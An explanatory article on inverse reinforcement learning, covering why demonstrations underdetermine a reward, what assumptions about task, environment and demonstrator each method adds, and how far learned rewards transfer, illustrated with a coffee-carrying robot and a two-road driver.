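# What must be assumed to learn a reward function, and how far learned rewards transfer

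## What is a learned reward function, and why does learning one need assumptions?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and an agent that follows it tries to maximise the total. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that scores well, whereas IRL starts with behaviour, such as a person driving a car or flying a helicopter, and searches for a reward that would explain it. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1960s as inverse optimal control, usually in terms of a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Economists call a closely related problem structural estimation.

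Learning a reward function is useful because good ones are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving. Most people can drive, but few could write down how much weight to give speed relative to following distance. But many different rewards fit the same behaviour, so every method needs assumptions to choose one.

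### A robot, a cup and a rug

A household robot carries a cup of cold coffee from the living-room table to the kitchen sink. A *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Here, that includes where the robot is, whether it holds the cup, and whether there is coffee on the floor. *Actions* are the moves the robot can make. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. The short route to the sink crosses a thick rug and takes two moves, while the long route stays on the tiles and takes four. The rug catches the robot's wheels, so moving onto it spills the coffee with probability 0.3.

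Suppose the owner's true reward is 10 when the cup reaches the sink, full or empty, and −8 for a spill. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, scales down the reward at each later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the first move counts in full, a reward on the second is multiplied by 0.9, a reward on the third by 0.81, and so on. The tiled route gives 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The rug route gives 10 × 0.9 = 9, minus an expected 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for the spill, which leaves 6.6.

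A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The best policy here goes around the rug, over the tiles. States, actions, dynamics, discount factor and reward make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the reward can attach to a state, to a state and action, or to a whole transition. A one-off penalty for spilling belongs to a transition, because the same move onto the rug sometimes causes a spill and sometimes does not.

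Now suppose the learner isn't given the reward. The owner (the *demonstrator*, or "expert" in much of the literature) steers the robot from table to sink by remote control, always taking the tiled route. The learner receives only the record of states and actions, and must find a reward that best explains that record.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

The obvious alternative is *behavioural cloning*, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations, so that in each state the robot does what the owner did. It works well in this house, with this rug.

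Then the owner replaces the rug with a flat mat, and the chance of a spill drops to 0.05. The short route is now worth 9 − 0.4 = 8.6, which is more than 7.29. The cloned policy still goes round by the tiles, but a robot that has the owner's reward can plan again and cross the mat.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this argument in the field's founding paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wrote that the reward, not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. In the house example, two numbers (10 and −8) replace a table of actions for every state. Arora and Doshi also argue that rewards transfer better, since a slight change in the noise of the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while the reward remains just as good.

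Economists have the same motive. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of car taxes in Denmark. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax had varied so little that the researchers could not predict the effect of a cut from past behaviour alone. They estimated what car owners want and then computed how those owners would respond to tax rates Denmark had never tried.

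These arguments are persuasive about the *true* reward, but they may not hold for a reward that an algorithm has recovered from demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's idea and then ask whether it holds for recovered rewards. The answer matters more for some uses than for others. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish using IRL to imitate a demonstrator from using it to learn the demonstrator's preferences. A false reward is good enough for imitation if the resulting behaviour looks right, but not for learning preferences or for use in a different house.

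### Why demonstrations cannot settle the reward

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns a total of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the owner's. This reward explains the careful trip round the tiles, but it would explain dropping the cup behind the sofa equally well. More demonstrations could not rule it out, because every behaviour is consistent with it. A reward of 1 at every step of an endless task has the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

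Ng and Russell's own mathematics makes the point exactly. Let the reward depend only on the state, and write it as a list of numbers R. Label the demonstrator's choice in each state as action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ the table under some other action a, I the identity matrix and γ the discount factor. The demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

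(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The middle factor adds up discounted future visits to each state, so multiplying it by R gives the long-run value of following the demonstrator. The inequality then requires that the demonstrator's action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Setting R to zero turns every line into 0 ≥ 0, which is true. The set of solutions is also large. Double any reward that passes and it still passes; add two that pass and so does their sum. Ng and Russell called this *degeneracy*, and they added rules of thumb for choosing among the survivors.

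Discarding the zero reward by hand does not solve the problem, because other sensible-looking rewards also fit the demonstrations. Suppose the learner proposes 10 for delivery, nothing for spills, and −2.4 for driving onto the rug. In the original house, this gives every route exactly the same expected total as the owner's reward, 7.29 by the tiles and 6.6 over the rug, so no number of demonstrations there can distinguish the two. Once the mat goes down, the two rewards favor different routes. The learned reward still gives −2.4 for crossing the rug, so the robot still takes the long way round.

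A different assumption about the owner gets rid of the zero reward. Many methods assume that people choose at random but favour better actions, with probabilities that grow exponentially with an action's long-run value. An owner with a zero reward would then choose each route with equal probability, and taking the tiles on nine trips in ten would be strong evidence against that. But Rawat and Rust point out that another reward always fits such a model perfectly. It gives each action the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it, which here is about −0.11 for setting off over the tiles and −2.30 for setting off over the rug. This reward restates the copied policy and contains nothing about sinks or coffee. An agent of the assumed kind would repeat the old behaviour with it under any dynamics. It differs from the true reward by a potential shaping term, which leaves the best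 policy unchanged in the original environment.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a straightforward version of their own method, trained to its optimum, recovers exactly this logarithm. In several of their experiments, the learned reward merely encouraged mimicry of the expert and failed when the environment changed. So a method can output something called a reward without having any of the advantage over cloning that Ng and Russell had in mind.

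Rawat and Rust also give a simple counting argument. With ten states and four actions, a policy has 30 free numbers, three per state. A reward for each pair of state and action has 40, not counting the discount factor or the hundreds of transition probabilities. Even perfect knowledge of the policy therefore gives too few equations to determine the reward.

### Three groups of assumptions

Something other than the demonstrations has to break these ties. What the methods add falls into three groups.

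| Group | What the method takes as given | In the household example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The form of the reward and the features it uses | Whether spills, rug contact or both can carry a weight |
| Environment | The dynamics, the discount factor, and what the learner observes | How often the rug causes a spill; how much a late delivery loses; whether the camera sees the floor |
| Demonstrator | How well the person acts, and by what rule | Whether the detour was the best route, a noisy choice or a habit |

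Assumptions about the task usually enter through *features*, the measured quantities from which a method builds the reward. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and this assumption is still common. With "cup delivered", "coffee spilled" and "wheels on rug" as features, the owner's weights are 10, −8 and 0, and the rival's are 10, 0 and −2.4. An engineer who leaves "coffee spilled" off the list rules out the owner's reward in favor of the rival before the owner has demonstrated anything by remote control.

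The same detour implies different preferences under different assumptions about the environment. Suppose avoiding the rug is the only possible reason for the detour over the tiles. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two deliveries are worth 9 and 7.29, so the owner's penalty for crossing the rug must exceed 1.71. A discount factor of 0.5 shrinks late rewards faster. The deliveries are then worth 5 and 1.25, so the penalty must exceed 3.75. Only the assumed discount factor differs between the two cases, and Rawat and Rust remark that researchers often treat it as known.

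Skalse and Abate find that most IRL algorithms use one of three *behavioural models* of the demonstrator. A behavioural model is an assumed link between a person's reward and what the person does. The three models assume, respectively, that the person acts optimally, chooses noisily in favour of better actions, or maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Skalse and Abate consider all three far simpler than any real human. They add in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a full account of the link would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science.

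Economists also commonly assume that people's beliefs about the dynamics match the real ones. If an owner wrongly thinks the rug tips robots over, that assumption fails, and the learner would mistake the false belief for a dislike of rugs. Conversely, if the reward is assumed to be known, behavior can be used to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers took the reward as known (1 for winning the game, 0 otherwise) and used the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

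Recent work on transfer still depends on assumptions like these. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change. The method assumes that the reward is linear in known features, with a known bound on the size of the weights. The quantity it minimises includes the best achievable value under each set of dynamics, so the learner must know or be able to simulate those dynamics. The method also assumes that the expert acts optimally up to a known degree of randomness, though the paper extends its results to experts who fall short of this, with some extra error. These assumptions are reasonable and the paper states them openly, but they require knowing a lot about an expert whose preferences are supposed to be unknown.

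### Three kinds of transfer

"Transferable" also needs defining. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (Jaquier, Welle and colleagues, 2023) classifies transfer by whether the robot, the environment or the task changes, alone or in combination. Much the same division is useful for learned rewards.

**New dynamics, same goal.** The mat replaces the rug, but the owner still wants the cup in the sink and the coffee off the floor. Nearly all the theory concerns this case, because "the same reward" has a clear meaning here. A natural measure for this case is *suboptimality*, the true reward lost by following a policy optimised for the learned reward instead of the true one. A robot optimising the rival reward goes round the mat and earns a true reward of 7.29 when it could have earned 8.6, so the rival reward's suboptimality is 1.31. A change of body can also count as new dynamics, provided the goal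 and the list of actions stay fixed. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests changes to the agent and to its surroundings under that condition.

**A new task in the same domain.** The owner now wants the whole dinner table cleared, including wine glasses and knives. The house and the robot are the same, but the demonstrations didn't cover everything that matters for the new task. Arora and Doshi expect that the learned reward will probably just need extending to cover new states. *GIFT* (2026), a robotics paper on adapting rewards to new situations, is more cautious. It argues that a reward fitted to particular objects and layouts can explain every demonstration, yet fail to capture what the person wanted and respond unpredictably to an object it doesn't cover. For example, a weight on spilled coffee gives no guidance about a wine glass near the edge of a table.

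**A new application or a new robot** may require redefining the states, actions and features before the old reward can be computed. For example, the cup-carrier's reward might be reused in a legged robot, or in a hospital ward where the thing to avoid is a patient's drip stand. Ravichandar and colleagues were discussing this kind of move in their 2020 survey of robot learning when they wrote that design choices do not carry over to other applications unmodified. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train another car in another city, which is a borderline case. Their theory treats it as a change of dynamics, which is fair if both cities share the same states, actions and goal, but optimistic if only the second city has trams.

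The bodies can differ even more. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) derives a reward from videos of people doing household tasks and uses it to train robots. A human hand and a gripper have no actions in common, so the method rewards the robot for making the objects move as they moved in the video. The researchers first train a cloned policy on a very small set of demonstrations for the task, so the robot does not start from the reward alone.

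## What do surveys of the field say about these assumptions?

Surveys of robot learning agree that an engineer has to choose the structure of a reward, and that the choice strongly affects the result. They agree less about how far the learned reward transfers. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) says that choices of reward structure need to be modified for each new application. Learning from demonstration means teaching a robot by example, and IRL is one branch of it.

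### The remark in its setting

Every reward-learning method assumes that good behaviour comes from optimising a hidden function, and tries to infer that function. Ravichandar and colleagues state that inferring it "requires making certain assumptions about the task and the environment", and they describe two families of methods that make different assumptions.

*Trajectory optimisation* began as a way to plan smooth, efficient motion between two points, using a cost function written by an engineer. To learn the cost function from demonstrations, researchers assume that the demonstrated path minimises it, choose its mathematical form based on what they think matters for the task, and fit the parameters. If the form has terms only for distance and smoothness, the household robot can learn how its owner weighs the two, but not that the owner minds coffee on the floor.

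Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the demonstrator maximises an unknown reward over a sequence of decisions. Researchers choose a linear or nonlinear form for the reward, depending on the problem's complexity, and add a rule for choosing among the many rewards that fit the demonstrated behaviour. Some IRL methods also need the transition probabilities, while others use samples of behaviour instead.

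Ravichandar and colleagues also describe the limits of both families. They write that the choice of structure isn't trivial and can significantly influence performance. Such choices "tend to depend on the task of interest" and therefore "cannot be applied to other applications without modification".

The same paragraph lists three other practical problems:

- **Poor demonstrations.** A learner that assumes good behaviour will read the owner's mistakes as preferences. Most remedies filter out bad demonstrations, or identify them when the majority are good. If most or all are bad, Ravichandar and colleagues doubt that demonstrations alone will be enough.
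- **Many training episodes.** Once the robot has a reward, it still has to find behaviour that scores well, and reinforcement learning can take a large number of attempts to do that.
- **Transition models.** These can be hard to derive. Elsewhere in the survey, Ravichandar and colleagues note that a model of a robot's own mechanics is also likely to change as the robot wears.

The survey's remark about structure is the plausible judgement of four experienced reviewers, but they cite no study for it. The only citations in that paragraph are for the points about training episodes and transition models. The survey also reports no experiment that moves a reward structure from one application to another and measures the loss. The remark starts with "tend to" and ends with "cannot", which is a much stronger claim, without data to support the change.

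The data would have been hard to find because, as Ravichandar and colleagues explain, researchers have no correct answer to compare against in states that the demonstrations don't cover. Researchers therefore plot the robot's behaviour from new starting points and inspect it, or count how often the robot succeeds. The survey calls for common benchmarks partly for this reason.

### Policies, rewards and plans

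Ravichandar and colleagues sort the field by which of three things the robot learns. The most abstract is a plan, which is a sequence or hierarchy of subtasks, such as picking up a cup, driving to the sink and putting the cup down. Each subtask has conditions that must hold before it starts and after it ends.

| What the robot learns | What the method assumes | What the robot still needs before it can act |
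|---|---|---|
| Policy | A learnable rule leads directly from the robot's inputs to good behaviour | A low-level controller, if the policy outputs paths instead of motor commands |
| Reward | The demonstrator was optimising a hidden function | A way to optimise the reward, with a model of the dynamics or many trials |
| Plan | The task divides into subtasks with some order among them | A skill for each subtask, which most methods take as known and fixed |

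Reward learning was less prominent in earlier robotics surveys. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) defined the field as deriving policies from examples of states and actions, and grouped the techniques into matching functions, dynamics models and plans.

Ng and Russell's founding argument for IRL was that the reward is the most succinct definition of a task. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also call it "more succinct than the policy". The 2020 survey by Ravichandar and colleagues seems to contradict this point, calling rewards less compact than policies because a reward relies on extra structure to produce the final policy.

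The two sides are counting different things. The household owner's reward is only two numbers, which is shorter than a table of actions, but the robot can't act on it without a map, the spill probabilities and a planner. Anyone who reuses the reward in another house has to supply those parts again, so the count that includes them is the useful one for transfer.

Policies depend on the task and the robot, as rewards do, so this dependence is not a reason to prefer copying a policy. Ravichandar and colleagues note that a policy expressed in joint angles depends on how the robot's joints connect, so it can't transfer directly to a different robot. Methods that learn policies, plans or rewards also all have settings that someone must choose, including the number of layers in a neural-network policy, the number of actions and states in a plan, and the type of function and number of features for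 a reward. Ravichandar and colleagues regard this hand-tuning as a serious drawback, since a main reason to teach robots by demonstration is to let non-experts program them.

### Two readings of the remark

Read literally, the 2020 remark is about the choice of structure. An engineer who picks a form and a list of features for one task will have to revisit them for another. A reader could easily read it as the much stronger claim that learned rewards never transfer.

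Ravichandar and colleagues list "platform independence" among the strengths of learning from demonstration in their survey. They write that several methods, including ones that learn rewards, work across many kinds of robot with only minimal modification, given a suitable common representation of the task and a low-level controller on each robot. But their one worked example is dynamical movement primitives, a way of encoding movements that researchers have used on robot arms, hands, humanoids and aircraft. That technique represents a policy, so its success is not evidence that a learned *reward* has transferred between robots.

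The household example shows why the two readings need separate tests. A learner that has recovered the owner's true weights still needs new features to clear the dinner table, though its penalty for spilled coffee may work as well as before. If the learner has the rival weights instead, its reward fails with the flat mat even though the list of features needs no change.

### What the IRL surveys promise

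Arora and Doshi say that another agent can use a learned reward "as is" if it shares the original agent's environment, actions and goals. (The 2018 version of their survey mentioned only environment and goals; the 2021 journal version added actions.) If the agents differ mildly, they say, the reward is still "a useful basis". This is close to what Ravichandar and colleagues wrote, but more hopeful in emphasis. The condition that the agents share an environment is hard to reconcile with Arora and Doshi's other claim, that changing the noise in the dynamics leaves the reward just as transferable, because changing the dynamics changes the environment.

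Their use of "generalisability" can also mislead a reader interested in transfer. They mean extending what the learner has inferred to new starting points and to states and actions missing from the demonstrations. Ravichandar and colleagues call this generalisation *within* a task, and keep the term "skill transfer" for moving to new but similar tasks. A method can generalise well within a task without ever having been tested on a new one.

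The same problem affects a standard measure, *inverse learning error*. Arora and Doshi define it as the difference between the value of the expert's policy and the value of the policy learned from the recovered reward, both scored with the true reward. In the original house, the rival reward's error from the starting point is zero because the robot takes the same route as the owner. Measuring the error there doesn't reveal the loss that occurs once the mat is down.

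Arora and Doshi explain why structure matters in more detail than Ravichandar and colleagues do. They list "sensitivity to correctness of prior knowledge" as one of the main challenges of IRL, and by prior knowledge they mean the features and the transition function. The features have to cover everything the expert cares about and distinguish between those things. For instance, a single feature for "trouble near the rug" would not distinguish contact with the rug from spilled coffee. If the expert's movements are noisy, the transition function has to model the noise precisely.

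One survey describes six early methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, as highly sensitive to the choice of features. According to the survey, no known method was designed specifically to reduce that dependence, although some are less affected by it.

Listing every conceivable feature loosens the theoretical bounds on error. For several methods that use a linear reward with bounded features, Arora and Doshi report that the probable bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of features, k. For maximum-entropy methods, which favour the least committed distribution over behaviour that matches the data, the bound grows with log k. Going from 10 features to 100 therefore multiplies the first bound by ten but only doubles the second. These are bounds, not measured errors.

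Some methods build their own features from simpler base features. Arora and Doshi report that one of these methods can reuse its reward in a slightly different environment if the base features are similar there. This softens the 2020 remark, but someone must still choose the base features. Arora and Doshi add that all such methods work only when those features can express the reward well enough.

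Adams, Cody and Beling are the most optimistic. They write that the reward learned in IRL is independent of the environment's dynamics, so the agent can simply compute a new policy when the dynamics change. This is true if the method has recovered the true reward, but not for the rival reward in the house, which depends on the old dynamics. Its −2.4 for touching the rug is the old spill probability times the owner's penalty, 0.3 × 8. The claim is also wrong for the rewards in Fu and colleagues' experiments that only encouraged the agent to mimic the expert.

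The surveys cite experiments by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, who in 2013 compared inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with copying the policy directly. When the true reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed fixed, estimating a reward often just added error. When the reward was simple (for example, sparse or dependent only on the state), or when the dynamics changed, IRL clearly did better. In 2017 they found that IRL could also do better with complicated rewards if the researchers supplied a good representation of the reward and the transition function.

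These results are good evidence that a learned reward can be more useful than a copied policy after a change in dynamics. They are weaker evidence that the reward is correct, since a policy copied from the old environment is easy to outperform in a new one. The 2017 result also depends on a good representation, a requirement that worried Ravichandar and colleagues because an engineer has to work out the representation for each task.

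Adams and colleagues are much more cautious about transfer between more dissimilar settings. They call transfer learning "underexplored" in IRL, particularly when the examples come from a different sample space, as might happen if the demonstrator and learner have different states or actions. They also describe the lack of widely adopted test-beds as a bottleneck, and Arora and Doshi make the same complaint.

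### Surveys since 2025

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) repeats the older case for transfer, presenting IRL as a "more generalizable" alternative to copying actions such as a right turn at a particular intersection. It also repeats the assumption that limits transfer, describing IRL as fitting the parameters of a reward whose form is already given. It adds that the problem has more than one solution.

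*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2025) covers a neighbouring problem, in which the learner infers the constraints a demonstrator respects, such as "never drive onto the rug" in the house example. It labels each method as discrete or continuous, and as stochastic or deterministic. These labels usefully refine the 2020 remark because they let a reader check some of a method's assumptions against a new application before trying it there.

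Other recent work reduces the need to choose features by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws on early apprenticeship learning and newer methods that train neural networks on human feedback. Arora and Doshi noted in 2021 that a neural-network reward doesn't need explicit features, but typically has far more parameters and takes more data to learn.

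## What does each main method assume in order to pick out one reward?

Most reward-learning methods follow a template that Arora and Doshi describe. They guess a reward, compute the behaviour it would produce, compare that with the demonstrations, adjust the guess, and repeat until the two are close. The methods differ in how they measure closeness and in what they do when several rewards come equally close. Most also need the dynamics to work out what behaviour a guessed reward would produce.

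### Linear rewards and a driver with two roads

Nearly all the early methods use a *linear reward*, in which the method learns a weight w for each feature φ:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Because the reward is linear in the features, a policy's value is w·μ, where μ is a list of k numbers called the policy's *feature expectations*. Each number is the discounted sum of one feature over a whole trip, averaged over trips. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every choice of weights.

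Suppose a driver can choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes and has a risk score of 1. Road B takes 14 minutes and has a risk score of 0. The driver takes road A on 80% of trips. Let the reward for a trip be −wₜ × minutes − wᵣ × risk, so that positive weights mean the driver dislikes travel time and risk. Road A is then worth 4wₜ − wᵣ more than road B. How much more often the driver takes the better road depends on the behavioural model, so we need a model to infer anything about the weights from the 80%. Skalse and Abate give formulas for the three standard models.

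Under *optimality*, the person always takes an action with the highest long-run value. *Boltzmann rationality* is the model of noisy choice, with the rule

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The number β sets how strongly value guides choice. At β = 0 the person picks blindly, and as β grows the person approaches optimality. Under *maximum causal entropy*, the person maximises the expected discounted sum of r + αH. Here H is the entropy of the person's choice in each state, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the available actions, and α is the weight on it.

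Read literally, optimality fixes the driver's trade-off at once. An optimal driver would use both roads only if they were equally good, so wᵣ = 4wₜ. The noisy models give a different answer. Because the driver makes only one choice, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and maximum causal entropy with α = 1 amount to the same thing, and the odds of A against B are exp(4wₜ − wᵣ). The observed odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. So

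4wₜ − wᵣ = 1.386.

One equation can't determine two weights. Both (wₜ, wᵣ) = (0.5, 0.614) and (1, 2.614) satisfy it. A thousand more trips on the same roads would make the 80% estimate more precise but wouldn't help distinguish between these pairs.

Their predictions differ as soon as the roads change. Suppose the driver faces a new pair of roads, where the fast road saves 4 minutes but adds 2 to the risk score. The first pair of weights puts the fast road ahead by 2 − 1.228 = 0.772, which gives it 68% of trips. The second pair puts it behind by 1.228, which gives it 23%. The literally optimal driver would never take it.

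Watching the driver on both pairs of roads would determine the weights. If the fast road's share on the new pair were 68%, subtracting one equation from the other would give wᵣ = 0.614. This works only because the learner already assumes that the reward is linear in these two features, that the weights are the same on every road, and that β is 1. If β were 2, every weight would be half as large.

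### Choosing the widest margin

Ng and Russell assumed optimality, and their condition for it (given earlier as an inequality) leaves a large set of rewards standing. To choose among them, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* picks the reward that best separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the resulting linear programme. Let Fₐ(s) be the row for state s in the table (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹, so that Fₐ(s)R measures how much the agent loses by taking action a there instead of the demonstrated one. The programme then finds the reward R that

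- maximises the sum over states of the smallest Fₐ(s)R, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards;
- keeps every Fₐ(s)R at zero or above, so that the demonstrated policy is optimal;
- keeps every reward between −Rₘₐₓ and Rₘₐₓ, since otherwise doubling the reward would always double the margin.

The learner must know the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the demonstrator's action in every state. The calculation is then efficient and usually gives one answer. But the demonstrations don't support the wide margin or the preference for few nonzero rewards, which, as Komanduru and Honorio point out, Ng and Russell chose in order to get a unique solution.

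In the driver example, if we treat road A as the driver's policy, allow weights between 0 and 1, and apply the same rule to the weights, the quantity to maximise is (4wₜ − wᵣ) − λ(wₜ + wᵣ). When λ is below 4, the best weights are wₜ = 1 and wᵣ = 0, which describe a driver who is indifferent to risk. When λ is above 4, both weights are zero, which describes a driver with no preferences. The engineer chooses between these results by setting λ.

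Komanduru and Honorio also analysed the case where the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Their version of the programme finds the smallest reward under which the demonstrated actions beat every alternative by a margin of at least 1. They proved that, with enough samples, this reward makes the demonstrated policy optimal under the true dynamics with high probability. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of how clearly any reward of fixed size can separate the demonstrated actions from the rest, so halving that separation quadruples the data needed. The guarantee covers the demonstrated policy in the original environment.

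Ng and Russell's 2000 method that needs the complete policy is little use to someone watching a driver, but they also proposed a third algorithm that works from sampled trips. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the version for an unknown model as impractical but an important first step.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, made the margin idea work on whole routes. Their learner gets several examples, each with its own map, features and known transition probabilities, and looks for one set of weights that fits them all. In simplified form, it minimises

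½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w·μᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w·μ + L(μ, μᵢ) for every alternative route μ on map i. L is a loss that counts how far the alternative strays from the demonstration, for example the number of places it visits that the teacher avoided. A very different route therefore has to score much worse, while a near-copy needs to score only slightly worse. The slack ζᵢ lets an example break the rule at a price, set by C.

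This lets the method tolerate some mistakes, but it loses the information about how often the driver takes each road. If a trip on the wrong road counts as a loss of 1 and weights can't be negative, the smallest weights that satisfy 4wₜ − wᵣ ≥ 1 are wₜ = 0.25 and wᵣ = 0. Unless C is very small, a driver who takes road A on 60% of trips gets the same weights as one who takes it on 80%, because the method penalizes the minority of trips as violations but doesn't otherwise use them to set the weights.

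Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots. Training on demonstrations that stayed on the road in one region of a map produced a planner that kept to roads in a separate region. Training on stealthier demonstrations from the same training region produced a planner that behaved quite differently. This is evidence that one set of features can support several behaviours and transfer them to new terrain, though both regions came from the same map and the tests used the same features and kind of planner.

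They also let an engineer add knowledge directly, for example by requiring that the penalty for one kind of terrain be at least twice that for another. In the example of the two roads, a similar rule about risk would do more to identify the reward than any number of extra trips.

### Matching averages

Abbeel and Ng aimed for behaviour that would score well under the true reward, rather than trying to find that reward. If a policy's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, its value lies within ε of the expert's under *every* linear reward whose weights' absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner therefore doesn't need to know which of those rewards is correct.

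Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights give the expert an advantage larger than ε. To match the expert's averages, the learner can then choose a policy from the list at random before each trip. Alternatively, a designer can inspect the list and pick one policy.

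A simpler *projection* version sets the weights equal to the expert's feature expectations minus the closest average found so far. For the driver, the averages to match are 10.8 minutes and a risk of 0.8. Start with a policy that always takes road B. The difference gives wₜ = 3.2 and wᵣ = −0.8, a driver who hates delay and enjoys danger. The best policy for those weights always takes road A, and an 80:20 mixture of the two policies matches the driver exactly, so the algorithm stops. Now start with road A instead. The weights come out as wₜ = −0.8 and wᵣ = 0.2, a driver who enjoys long journeys and dislikes danger. The algorithm again reaches the perfect 80:20 mixture. (Rescaling the features to lie between 0 and 1, as the theory requires, would change the sizes of these weights but not their signs.)

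Abbeel and Ng say plainly that their algorithm need not recover the underlying reward. What they do guarantee is quite strong. The expert only has to be trying to maximise the reward, without necessarily succeeding. The number of demonstrations that suffices is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, so a huge road network with few features can need few demonstrations. If the true reward also contains a small part that the features can't express, performance falls by an amount proportional to the size of that part. All of this requires a way to find good policies for any proposed reward, from known dynamics or a simulator, and it holds in the environment where the matching took place.

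Many mixtures of policies can match the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the most evenly spread distribution over paths that still matches. Any other matching distribution would favour some paths for reasons that the features don't support. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z,

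where f is the path's feature totals and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7.

The method fits the weights in small steps, each in the direction of the observed feature averages minus the predicted ones. When each action has only one possible outcome, there are no local optima short of the best fit, so the search finds it. Ziebart and colleagues proposed the method partly because margin methods struggle when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than everything else. That happens whenever people are inconsistent or can see something that the planner's map leaves out.

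The maximum-entropy principle picks out one distribution over *paths*, but several sets of weights can produce it. All the weights on the line 4wₜ − wᵣ = 1.386 predict the same 80:20 split. Plain gradient steps from zero weights end at wₜ = 0.326 and wᵣ = −0.082. These weights describe a driver who slightly likes risk and would take the fast road on the new pair 81% of the time. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which Ziebart and colleagues' update rule resembles, favours wₜ = 0.347 and wᵣ = 0, which give an 80% forecast. The starting point and the penalty each act here as an assumption about how people feel about danger, though neither looks like one.

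Richer data reduce the problem. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They fitted a weight for each of 22 counts, such as turns and miles of each road type. They assumed that a driver's weights don't depend on the destination, so trips between thousands of places could supply the varied trade-offs that the two roads lack.

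| Method | Average share of route distance predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fastest route by estimated travel time | 72.4% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction, lowest-cost route | 77.7% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% |

Maximum entropy scores highest, but it beats the Boltzmann model by only about one percentage point and a rule that learns nothing from the drivers by less than seven. The test trips came from the same city as the training trips. The researchers had also discarded roughly 30% of trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, which removed some of the driving that would be hardest to explain with a model of purposeful route choice.

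### Random outcomes and causal entropy

The 2008 method suited Pittsburgh's roads because taking a turn reliably leads to the next street. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues approximated the weight of each path by multiplying its exp(w·f) by the probability that the dynamics produce it. They assumed that random transitions have only a limited effect on behaviour.

The household robot example violates that assumption. Crossing the rug earns 9 if the coffee stays in the cup, with probability 0.7, and 1 if it spills. The tiled route earns 7.29 for certain. The approximation gives the rug a weight of 0.7 × e⁹ + 0.3 × e¹, or about 5,673, and the tiles a weight of e^7.29, or about 1,466. It therefore predicts that the owner will cross the rug on 79% of trips, though the tiles are worth more on average. Even an infinite penalty for spills would leave the prediction at 79%, because nearly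 all of the rug's weight comes from crossings without a spill. A learner using this approximation could therefore never explain an owner's preference for the tiles by a dislike of spills.

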